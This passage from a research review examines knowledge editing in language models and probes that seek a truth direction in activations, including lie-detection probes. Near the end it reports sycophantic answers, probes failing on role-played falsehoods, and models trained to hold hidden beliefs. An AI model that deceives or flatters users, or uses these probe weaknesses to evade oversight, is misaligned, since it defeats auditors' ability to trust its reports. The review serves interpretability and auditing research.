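ROME's high success rate might explain part of this. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation. They tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and they varied the goal: inserting a false answer, restoring the answer the model gave when noise hid the subject, erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and forcing it to appear despite the noise. Across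 these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when they forced the true answer to appear despite the noise, which is the task most like tracing. The conclusion held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with a different localisation method, and when they scored edits on rewordings and on similar subjects.

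### Why a successful edit does not show where the fact was

A transformer adds up the contributions of its layers, so an edit at one layer can outweigh a fact the model retrieves at another. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 points to the score for "Seattle" whenever the text mentions the Space Needle. An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 points to "Paris" will change the answer, even though layer 15 still adds its 4 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that something like this happens, writing that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

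Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold the new fact, but not that it held the old one. The algebra behind the edit works for any matrix, whether or not training stored facts there, so it isn't evidence that layer 18 held the old fact either. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME's update to several matrices in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

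Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, constructed a case in which evidence from editing looks very strong but is misleading. They studied truthful answering in Alpaca-7B rather than a stored fact. Earlier work had used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and had made its answers more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. When Wang and Veitch did the same to 16 random heads, it worked much worse, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special. They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, both sets did about as well as fine-tuning the model for truthfulness without restricting the changes to particular heads. Five of 24 single heads picked at random also did as well when edited alone.

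The same problem could affect comparisons between layers in fact editing. If a method works better at layer 6 than at layer 20, this may be because the method suits layer 6.

### The case for localisation

These results don't refute the claim that facts have storage sites. Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the output. They also credited tracing with identifying the last token of the subject's name as important, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. Ablation is better evidence of storage than editing is. An added signal can override a fact from almost anywhere, but removing weights stops recall only if recall needed them. This objection therefore doesn't apply to Elhelo and colleagues' ablations, which damaged one fact in one task and mostly spared the rest.

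Tracing may also help choose a region of the network, even if it cannot choose a layer for each fact. *Moir* (2026), an editing method, uses it to select seven adjacent layers in each model, such as layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in models that generate text by filling in blanks over several steps. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were almost exactly those where edits worked best (a correlation of 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing effects had already declined. These correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so they are compatible with the result from GPT-J.

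*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) makes the stronger claim that locating the mechanism behind a piece of knowledge makes both editing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) more robust. Robustness is a better test of location than a changed answer, because an edit that only outweighs the old fact leaves it where another prompt or further training might bring it back. An edit to the weights that produce the fact should be harder to reverse. Researchers have easily reversed edits made by ROME and its successors, which by this standard counts against the view that those methods replace the stored fact.

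### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single change that would undo many unrelated edits. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix, and multiplied the two entry by entry to delete the weights where the mask has a zero. They trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while deleting few weights and keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model.

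In GPT-2 XL, the finished mask deleted 10% of the weights in the edited matrix. On 1,700 edits outside its training set, it made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of cases, up from 0.2% before masking. In 77% of cases, it restored the model's top answer from before the edit. The mask also reversed 77% of edits involving kinds of relation absent from its training. Masks for MEMIT, and for Llama and Qwen models, reversed between 68% and 79% of unseen edits. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

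They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress facts rather than overwrite them. In their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and attention in later layers concentrates on it, which keeps the original fact from reaching the output. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times as much to the answer as it normally does. Contributions from attention rose sharply after that layer, while those from later MLP layers followed a similar pattern for the edited and original facts. The mask reduced the contributions from attention.

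The reversals are good evidence that most edits leave the model with enough information to produce the old answer. A mask can only delete weights, and it was not trained on the test facts. In the two-dimensional example, deleting the weight that sends k to its new value gives (0, 0), not the old output, (1, 0). So when a masked network outputs "Seattle" again, the information must come from weights that remain after both the edit and the mask.

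The edit may still have overwritten part of what the model stored. ROME is designed to replace the edited layer's output for the subject, Wk, with v*. If several layers contribute to "Seattle", the edit can overwrite one contribution and outweigh the others. The reversals fit this mix of overwriting and suppression as well as they fit suppression alone.

The evidence about attention also has another possible explanation. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* found that attention normally carries attributes from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. Any edit that places a strong new attribute at that position should therefore increase what attention contributes. Showing that attention suppresses the old fact would require limiting this increase while leaving the edited layer's signal intact. The mask does not do this in GPT-2 XL because it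 also removes the signal.

The mask mostly deletes weights that ROME did not change much. In GPT-2 XL, only 18% of the deleted weights had changed a lot, and the average change at the deleted positions was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. The mask may work by disturbing something that both edited and ordinary facts rely on. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, applied masks of this type to unedited models and found that they usually made factual recall worse. In GPT-2 XL, recall fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on which editing method they had trained the mask for.

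Holmov and colleagues interpret the drop in new edits' success rate to 38% as proof that edits need the mechanism the mask removes. But more than a third of edits succeeded without that mechanism, so it is not strictly necessary. It would also help to know how far the success rate falls with a different mask of the same size.

The mask repaired some general damage in GPT-2 XL. ROME's edits raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it down to 25.7. But repairing damage doesn't seem to be all the mask does, because in Llama-3.2 the edits hardly affected perplexity and the mask still reversed 79% of them.

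### Recovering old answers without changing the weights

Baser and colleagues avoided the difficulties of masking by leaving the edited weights unchanged. They trained 16 vectors, placed before the prompt, to make the model give its original answers about 1,000 edited facts, then tested the same vectors on 1,000 other edited facts. Across three models and five editing methods, the model's top answer matched its pre-edit answer in 80% of the held-out cases. For AlphaEdit, it matched in 80% to 85%. A prefix made of ordinary text recovered the original answer in 49% of cases on average.

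A prefix could do this by weakening the edit. Under the edit's formula, the layer's output shifts in proportion to the overlap between the current key and the edited one. Text before the subject's name alters the key, so the right prefix can reduce the overlap until the edit has little effect. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the edit's contribution by 64% to 87%. However, it reduced the contribution by similar amounts for facts that it failed to recover, so this weakening cannot be the whole explanation.

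The prefix also improved recall in unedited models, from 35.8% to 55.1% on average. Some of that gain may come from prompting the model to name an answer straight away, but the improvement suggests that the prefix helps with recall in general and does not only cancel edits. Recovering an answer shows that the edited weights can still produce it when given a suitable input, but Baser and colleagues say this does not prove that the original knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation.

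Edited models sometimes return to their old answers without any trained prefix. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct models edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer every time on the standard test, but reverted in 72.5% of cases with the summary. Xie and colleagues had selected facts that were prone to revert, so this is not the failure rate for edits in general. The summary also mentions the old answer, so the model could have copied it from there. Xie and colleagues traced the reversal to attention heads in later layers, and found directions in the weights of those heads that encode the old answer. Holmov and colleagues described later attention as what makes an edited model give the new answer, whereas here it restores the old one. Both could be right if attention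 carries forward whichever answer the context favours.

### Edits that do not carry over to other questions

A person who comes to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris will say so and will also choose "Paris" in a quiz. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same holds for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after its weights are edited. Using AlphaEdit and two methods that compute a weight change directly from the requested edit, RLEdit and UltraEdit, they edited 1,000 facts to replace the model's own answers with those in a standard dataset. They then asked multiple-choice questions that offered both the old and new answers. They call it "surface compliance" when a model generates the new answer but does not choose it.

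| Editing method | Generated the new answer | Chose the new answer | Chose it after an opposing edit and a repeat of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% | n/a |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 34.2% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit changed the answers the model generated far more than the answers it chose. Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits imitate the target without changing the underlying memory. Elhelo and colleagues' work suggests instead that generating and choosing depend on partly different weights, and that these edits mainly reached the weights for generating. AlphaEdit changed both kinds of answer, so the weights it alters must affect more than one task. It also did more damage elsewhere, lowering scores on general benchmarks as edits accumulated. *Believe It or Not* found that AlphaEdit's edits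 were shallow by broader measures of belief.

The last column shows that edits are hard to undo by further editing. Gu and colleagues changed each fact to a third answer and then repeated the first edit. Under AlphaEdit, the model chose the intended answer 56.8% of the time after the repeated edit, compared with 79.4% after the first edit alone. The earlier changes had left effects in the weights that the repeated edit did not remove.

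Edits also tend not to change facts that follow from the edited one. If Lyon became the capital of France, the answers to many other questions should change too. Cohen and colleagues studied these "ripple effects" in 2023. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings as showing that an edit can leave a model's knowledge of the world incoherent. Holmov and colleagues argue that suppression explains this, because an edit that only blocks one fact would leave the others unchanged. But overwriting would have the same result if the model stored the related facts separately. Replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" at one site would not alter a separate record of the city where the French parliament meets.

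The consequences of an edit are not always clear. Nishi and colleagues ask whether a model taught that Reggie Miller, rather than Michael Jordan, was the NBA's most valuable player in 1998 should also conclude that Miller played for Jordan's team. To avoid such questions, they trained a small transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings, where each fact states which entity lies one to four places away in a given direction. The consequences of an edit are exact in this world, because changing which entity is next to another also changes which one is two places away. Before editing, the model's internal representations of the entities also formed rings. ROME edits distorted these rings, sometimes beyond recognition, and the model became worse at recalling facts and at working out new ones. Edits that moved an entity further from its original place caused more distortion.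 Nishi and colleagues saw similar effects when they edited facts about the days of the week in Llama and Mamba models.

An edit can therefore change related facts in the wrong way. In the two-dimensional example, the output for (0.8, 0.6) changed because that key overlapped with k. The overlap depends on how similar the network's activations are for two subjects, and nothing ensures that it matches what one fact implies about the other.

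### What remains of facts a model seems to have forgotten

Most editing experiments use facts from the model's original training, which may have stored them in many places. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, used invented facts, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when cooled below −10 °C, so any trace of them had to come from training the experimenters controlled. They taught Qwen3-4B twenty such facts one after another by fine-tuning, which adjusted attention and MLP weights throughout the network rather than at a chosen site. In one condition they repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats, and in another they used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

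After the twentieth fact, the model answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones correctly if it had learned from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues then looked at facts from the repeated-statement condition for which the model failed every question. There were 54 such cases over three training runs. For each, they measured how much of the original gain in the log probability of a statement of the fact remained:

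retained share = (L_final − L_original) / (L_taught − L_original)

Here L is the log probability of the statement in the final model, in the original model, or just after the model learned the fact. The median share was 69%. In these cases, 68.8% of the wrong answers contained material from facts the model learned later. Later training apparently changed the model's answers without removing most of what it had learned about the earlier statements.

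O'Neill and colleagues note that this is indirect evidence. They measured one statement per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the right answer from the model. Part of the gain might also come from the style of the training sentences, which later facts shared. It would help to measure how much the model's probability rose for similar statements it was never trained on. Even so, the result gives auditors another reason not to treat a model's failure to answer questions about a fact as proof that the fact is gone.

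## Probing and steering studies: whether activations carry a direction for truth

A model's answers don't always reflect what it has learned, so an auditor may want to give it a statement and examine its activations instead. Researchers who do this have repeatedly found directions that separate true statements from false ones. They disagree about how many of these directions there are and whether the directions track truth or something usually correlated with it.

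### A direction found without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from a logical property of truth: of a statement and its negation, exactly one is true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), answers each question in a dataset with both "Yes" and "No" and records the activations for the two versions, x⁺ and x⁻. It then looks for a probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, that minimises the average over all pairs of

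[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve this without learning anything, so the second term is small only when one of the outputs is close to zero. For example, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, while outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04. CCS never uses the correct answers, which makes it attractive for questions that people cannot answer themselves.

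Properties other than truth also switch between a statement and its negation. Someone who accepts a claim presumably rejects its negation, so if a text mentions such a person, a probe for that person's opinion would also have a low loss. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) summarise two such critiques in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argued that consistency is not enough to isolate truth. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that for any CCS probe there is an arbitrary probe with the same loss, and showed in experiments that unsupervised probes miss the model's knowledge when truth is not the most prominent feature of the data. CCS also does not identify which end of its direction means "true", so its users need at least a few labels.

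### Labelled statements and the difference of means

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on activations for statements labeled true or false, on topics such as cities and animals. It outperformed the language model's own predictions, but according to Schouten and colleagues, its outputs also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Marks and Tegmark reduced this kind of problem by using a single template and topic for each of their main datasets, so the sentences within a dataset differed in little besides their truth.

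Marks and Tegmark also favoured the difference-of-means probe, which in symbols is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations for true and false statements, and a statement with activation x gets the score θ · x. The usual alternative, logistic regression, finds the direction that best separates the training statements, which may differ from the direction along which the network represents truth. Suppose truth shifts the activation along (1, 0), while another feature, such as sentence length, shifts it along (1, 1). Logistic regression may give a direction close to (1, −1), because sentence length doesn't affect scores along that direction. This direction classifies statements well, but adding it to an activation also changes the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with truth. If sentence length is unrelated to truth in the data, the difference of means recovers (1, 0).

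Marks and Tegmark checked whether the direction applied across topics by training probes on one dataset and testing them on others. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish-English translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy, regardless of the training method. Numbers and vocabulary have little in common, so a feature of either topic would not easily explain this result. They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely nonfactual text. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets, especially those where true sentences tend to be improbable.

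*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that such probes rely on what the model learned in training, not just on accidental patterns. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes for statements about animals reached an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements. When Bao and colleagues replaced the model's weights with random numbers and retrained the probes, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

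### What steering adds

To test whether the network uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations along them and measured the effect on the output. Their prompts contained a few translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a new translation for the model to label. When the new translation was false, they added θ to the residual stream around the end of the statement, scaled so that the probe would see the average false statement as the average true one. They then calculated

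effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over unaltered false statements, unaltered true statements, or false statements with the shift. An effect of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled true ones. For true statements, they subtracted θ and calculated the effect in the same way.

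| Text that supplied the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
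| Cities and their negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction changed the labels far more than the logistic regression direction did, although both probes classified the translations about equally well. So a probe's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much its direction influences the output.

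The last row complicates the truth claim, because a direction taken from likely and unlikely text had a large effect on the labels even though the corresponding probe classifies truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that true translations also tend to be probable text, so a shift towards likely text may act like a shift towards truth. If that is right, the experiment shows that the direction affects the output but doesn't show whether it represents truth or likelihood. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the true statements tend to be improbable, would be a better test.

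These experiments also concern only how a model labels statements, and we have seen that labelling a fact and recalling it can depend on different weights. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested whether steering changes what a model asserts in its own answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed each head's output x to

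x + ασθ

at every token the model generated. Here θ is the direction from false to true answers, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and α, which they set to 15, controls the strength.

Steering raised the share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 49.1% in LLaMA-7B, and from 32.7% to 66.6% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. A model can score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything, and stronger steering made that reply more common. Li and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a score that also requires answers to be informative, which rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca.

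In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, the baseline for this combined score was 30.5%. Random directions raised it only to 31.2%, CCS directions to 33.4%, the probes' own weights to 34.8%, and the difference of means to 42.3%. So the effect depends on the direction, and the difference of means again worked best. Wang and Veitch's results with random heads suggest that the choice of heads matters much less.

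It's less clear that steering works because the directions encode truth. Showing LLaMA-7B example questions and answers raised its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA to 49.5%, about as much as steering did. TruthfulQA rewards caution, so both methods may work partly by making the model more cautious. Steering along the same directions also improved multiple-choice accuracy on two sets of ordinary factual questions, from 46.6% to 51.3% on one and from 89.6% to 91.1% on the other. Caution would not obviously help on these questions, but the gains are much smaller than on TruthfulQA.

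Li and colleagues also reported that their probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers LLaMA-7B generated, which they took as a sign that the model holds information it fails to output. The comparison favours the probes because they only had to choose between true and false, where guessing is right about half the time, and were trained on labelled answers from the same benchmark.

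### The problem of negation

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the CCS experiments and those of Azaria and Mitchell in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Neither kind of probe generalized to negated statements, even when the training data included some. A probe that classifies "Paris is in France" correctly but "Paris is not in France" incorrectly is hardly measuring the model's beliefs.

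Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by separating two directions. The general truth direction points from false to true for every statement. The polarity-sensitive direction points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones. They found both in several model families, including Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral.

A small calculation shows how a probe can go wrong when both are present. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation is

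a = tG + tpP

where G is the general direction, P is the polarity-sensitive direction, and the two are orthogonal with lengths 1 and 2. For affirmative statements, a = t(G + P), so the average true activation is G + P and the average false one is −(G + P). A difference-of-means probe fitted to affirmative statements is therefore θ = 2(G + P), and its scores are

- affirmative statements: θ · a = 2t(1 + 4) = 10t
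- negated statements: θ · a = 2t(1 − 4) = −6t

The probe separates true statements from false ones perfectly within each group, but it labels every true negated statement false and every false one true. If we fit it to equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, P cancels out of the averages. The probe is then θ = 2G, and every statement scores 2t.

Poulis and colleagues measured how strong the two directions are in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. This is close to the 4-to-1 ratio in the example, where the lengths are 2 and 1, because variance depends on the square of the length. It would explain why their probes for affirmative statements got negated ones backwards in the early layers. At layer 12, each direction explained about a third. If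 the lengths in the example were equal, every negated statement would score zero and the probe would have to guess. By layer 16, the general direction explained more of the variation, the polarity-sensitive direction explained less, and the probes also worked on negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues examined layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the network's processing, and that the truth direction separates from polarity in later layers. An auditor who trains a probe on plain statements and uses it on an early layer could therefore get systematically reversed results.

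Bao and colleagues found that how well probes handle negation also depends on the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted the topics for which the probes did better than chance on negated statements. The count was zero for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They infer that only capable models represent truth consistently. The choice of layer may partly explain these differences. They read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, and a later layer might have given that model a higher count.

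### One direction or many

Bao and colleagues report good transfer beyond negation. Probes trained only on simple statements did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam questions, and on trivia. In one test, they sampled 20 answers to each trivia question from Llama-3.1-8B, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 64.1% among the answers that a probe classified as true, though more than a third of those were still wrong.

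Probes fail to transfer to tasks that require the model to keep count. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five cities. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities. A model can handle two cities by checking each one separately, so counting itself seems to be the difficulty.

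Poulis and colleagues argue that the model must be able to do the task, since a probe can learn to read the answer from its activations. But the probe's score of 0.82 is well below the near-perfect scores on simpler statements, and they did not check whether the model itself answers correctly. If the model often miscounts, even a probe that tracked its beliefs perfectly would disagree with the correct labels. Scoring the probe against the model's own answers would show how much of the failure comes from the model's mistakes.

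In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: truth by definition, by observation, by logic, within a fictional world, and according to common ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than guessing on sycophantic answers, in which the model changes its original answer to match the user's. A probe trained on every kind of data at once did well on all of it, including the sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes trained on one kind of data fail to find it.

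They also found directions specific to one kind of truth. They trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left until they had removed several shared directions. They then trained a separate probe on each kind of truth. Some of these probes classified their own kind accurately but the others at close to chance. On this account, general and specific truth directions both exist, which would explain why earlier studies disagreed.

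A probe can work everywhere without corresponding to anything general in the model. Suppose a network represents the truth of factual statements along (1, 0) and the honesty of its replies to users along (0, 1). The direction (1, 1) would classify both, but it would be the experimenter's sum of two separate features. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility because their general direction steered the model poorly. Shifting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along the specific directions raised the log probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They caution that these effects are small and that the test used only factual questions, which favor directions learned from facts.

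The sycophancy result could also mean that the model changed its assessment rather than lied. In these examples, the user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and gives an answer to a technical question. Ying and colleagues treat the model's answer without this information as its true belief, so they count a changed answer as a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, and if it changed the model's assessment, a truth probe would be right not to flag the new answer. They did find that factual probes detected sycophancy better before the model's post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, than after it (0.74 compared with 0.62 in the 70B model). Post-training evidently changed how the network represents these answers, but this does not settle whether they are lies.

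Other researchers infer from the angles between directions that there are separate kinds of truth. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) calculated difference-of-means directions for school science questions, biology exam questions, and TruthfulQA. The three directions were nearly orthogonal in two small models, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.15, and partly aligned in a third model. Yet using the science direction to help pick answers to exam questions in related subjects raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points over the models' ordinary choices.

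Ying and colleagues explain how directions that look unrelated can agree in practice. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, but ordinary cosine similarity counts all of them equally. They propose weighting by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

similarity(u, w) = uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw)

Two probes, u = (1, 3) and w = (1, −3), have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they seem almost opposed. But if the activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the similarity weighted by variance is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83. In the experiments, this weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The high figure is less surprising because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores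 on the test data. Still, near-orthogonal directions are weak evidence for separate notions of truth.

### Familiar wording and common opinion

The true statements in these datasets are mostly familiar and written in ordinary prose, and a probe might be relying on that. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typing errors to statements, rearranged their clauses to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes for each altered version to test whether true and false statements could still be separated at all. They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was.

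On the original simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Haller and colleagues found that this separation weakened as the text became less familiar, in every model family and dataset they tried. It also weakened for exam questions that the model answered correctly under ordinary test conditions. They conclude that what the model represents as true depends on superficial resemblance to its training data.

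The probes' loss of accuracy may reflect the model's limits more than flaws in the probes. Haller and colleagues also asked the model directly whether each statement was true, and by their measure its own judgements deteriorated faster than the probes' did. If a model can no longer make sense of a badly misspelled sentence, an accurate probe should find no clear sign in its activations that the sentence is true or false. For an auditor, this means a probe may fail to find a belief because of how the statement is worded.

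Common opinion is harder to rule out. The statement that Paris is in France is true, but it is also what nearly everyone believes and writes. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from common belief, and Bao and colleagues suspect that probes capture the overlap between the two. This would not matter much for most audits, but it would for a question on which the model had reached a different conclusion from most of the people whose writing it learned from.

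TruthfulQA offers some evidence on whether a direction tracks belief or common opinion, because popular answers to its questions are often wrong. Armstrong and colleagues found that the direction from science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, although a direction computed from 50 labelled TruthfulQA examples chose the right answer 72% to 81% of the time. We would expect the transfer to fail if the science direction tracked common opinion, but also if it tracked belief and these small models shared the popular misconceptions. In the second case, the TruthfulQA direction might track something else that distinguishes the benchmark's correct answers, such as a more careful tone.

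### Instructions and surrounding text

A probe's reading of a statement can also depend on the surrounding text. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the truth directions in the two cases were nearly orthogonal, while different ways of asking for a judgement produced similar directions. Asking for a judgement also helped some probes transfer to other topics. Probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to statements about cities with plain statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgement.

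In control experiments, putting the meaningless sentence "Green table running bright." in front of the statement also changed the direction, though less, and did not improve transfer. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but dropped the word "Answer", the direction stayed close to the one for plain statements, so the question alone doesn't produce the change. Possibly, once the prompt calls for an answer, the probe reads the answer the network is about to give. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the end of such prompts translate directly into words like "true".

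A truth probe should be somewhat sensitive to context. If a text has just established that a city is in the northern hemisphere, the claim that its shortest days come in June should look less plausible. Schouten and colleagues tested this by placing a premise before a hypothesis. They trained a logistic-regression probe for Llama-2-7B on hypotheses without any premise. The probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise, and 0.24 after a contradicting one.

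The probe also responded to text that should have made no difference. Schouten and colleagues found that replacing the premise with random characters moved the probe's output 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise moved it 0.90 times as much. Training a probe on examples with premises reduced these figures to 0.52 and 0.58. Irrelevant text may therefore have shifted a single reading considerably.

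They also steered the premise in Llama-2-13B by moving its activations towards "false", then used the same direction to measure the probability of the hypothesis. Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and those it contradicted became more probable. This is some of the better evidence that the network uses the direction, because moving one statement along it changed the measured probability of another as logic would require.

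### Conversations and roles

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a truth direction through longer exchanges with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They fitted the direction to basic yes-or-no questions about science, using the model's activations as it processed each possible answer. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. After that, false answers scored as more factual than true ones along the fitted direction.

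This suggested that the direction tracked which answer was appropriate, so they fitted a new one to data that included opposite-day prompts, requiring it to pick out the factual answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it. They used it to examine a conversation in which an AI claims to be conscious, and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. Readings for questions about the topic of the conversation reversed, while those for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout. The accuracy of the model's answers to questions related to the chakra conversation also fell from 77.8% to zero.

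Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role play rather than changes of belief. When a script had two AIs argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was playing. Replaying a conversation written by a different model was enough to cause a reversal, but science fiction on similar themes, presented as stories, had much less effect. The swings are good evidence that the direction follows the current role, but nobody in these experiments checked whether the network also keeps a separate record of what is true outside the role. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that truth directions arise because true statements tend to occur near other true statements in training text, and false ones near other false ones. If so, we should expect the directions to depend somewhat on earlier text.

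The reversals also affect steering. Lampinen and colleagues found that adding the same vector could have opposite effects on the model's answers at different points in a conversation. An intervention tested only on isolated questions may therefore have the opposite of its intended effect.

Ying and colleagues instructed models to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed the instruction with true or false statements. They labeled each statement by what the user would expect, so a false statement counted as honest and a true one as a lie. On these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth should score close to 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations should score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, which matches neither.

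von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied the same problem with answers that the models had written themselves. They collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight probes from earlier work. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. In that comparison, a probe gets no help from recognising that the model is playing a part and has to distinguish the answers themselves. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, likewise found that probes which detect lies told on instruction lose much of their accuracy on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

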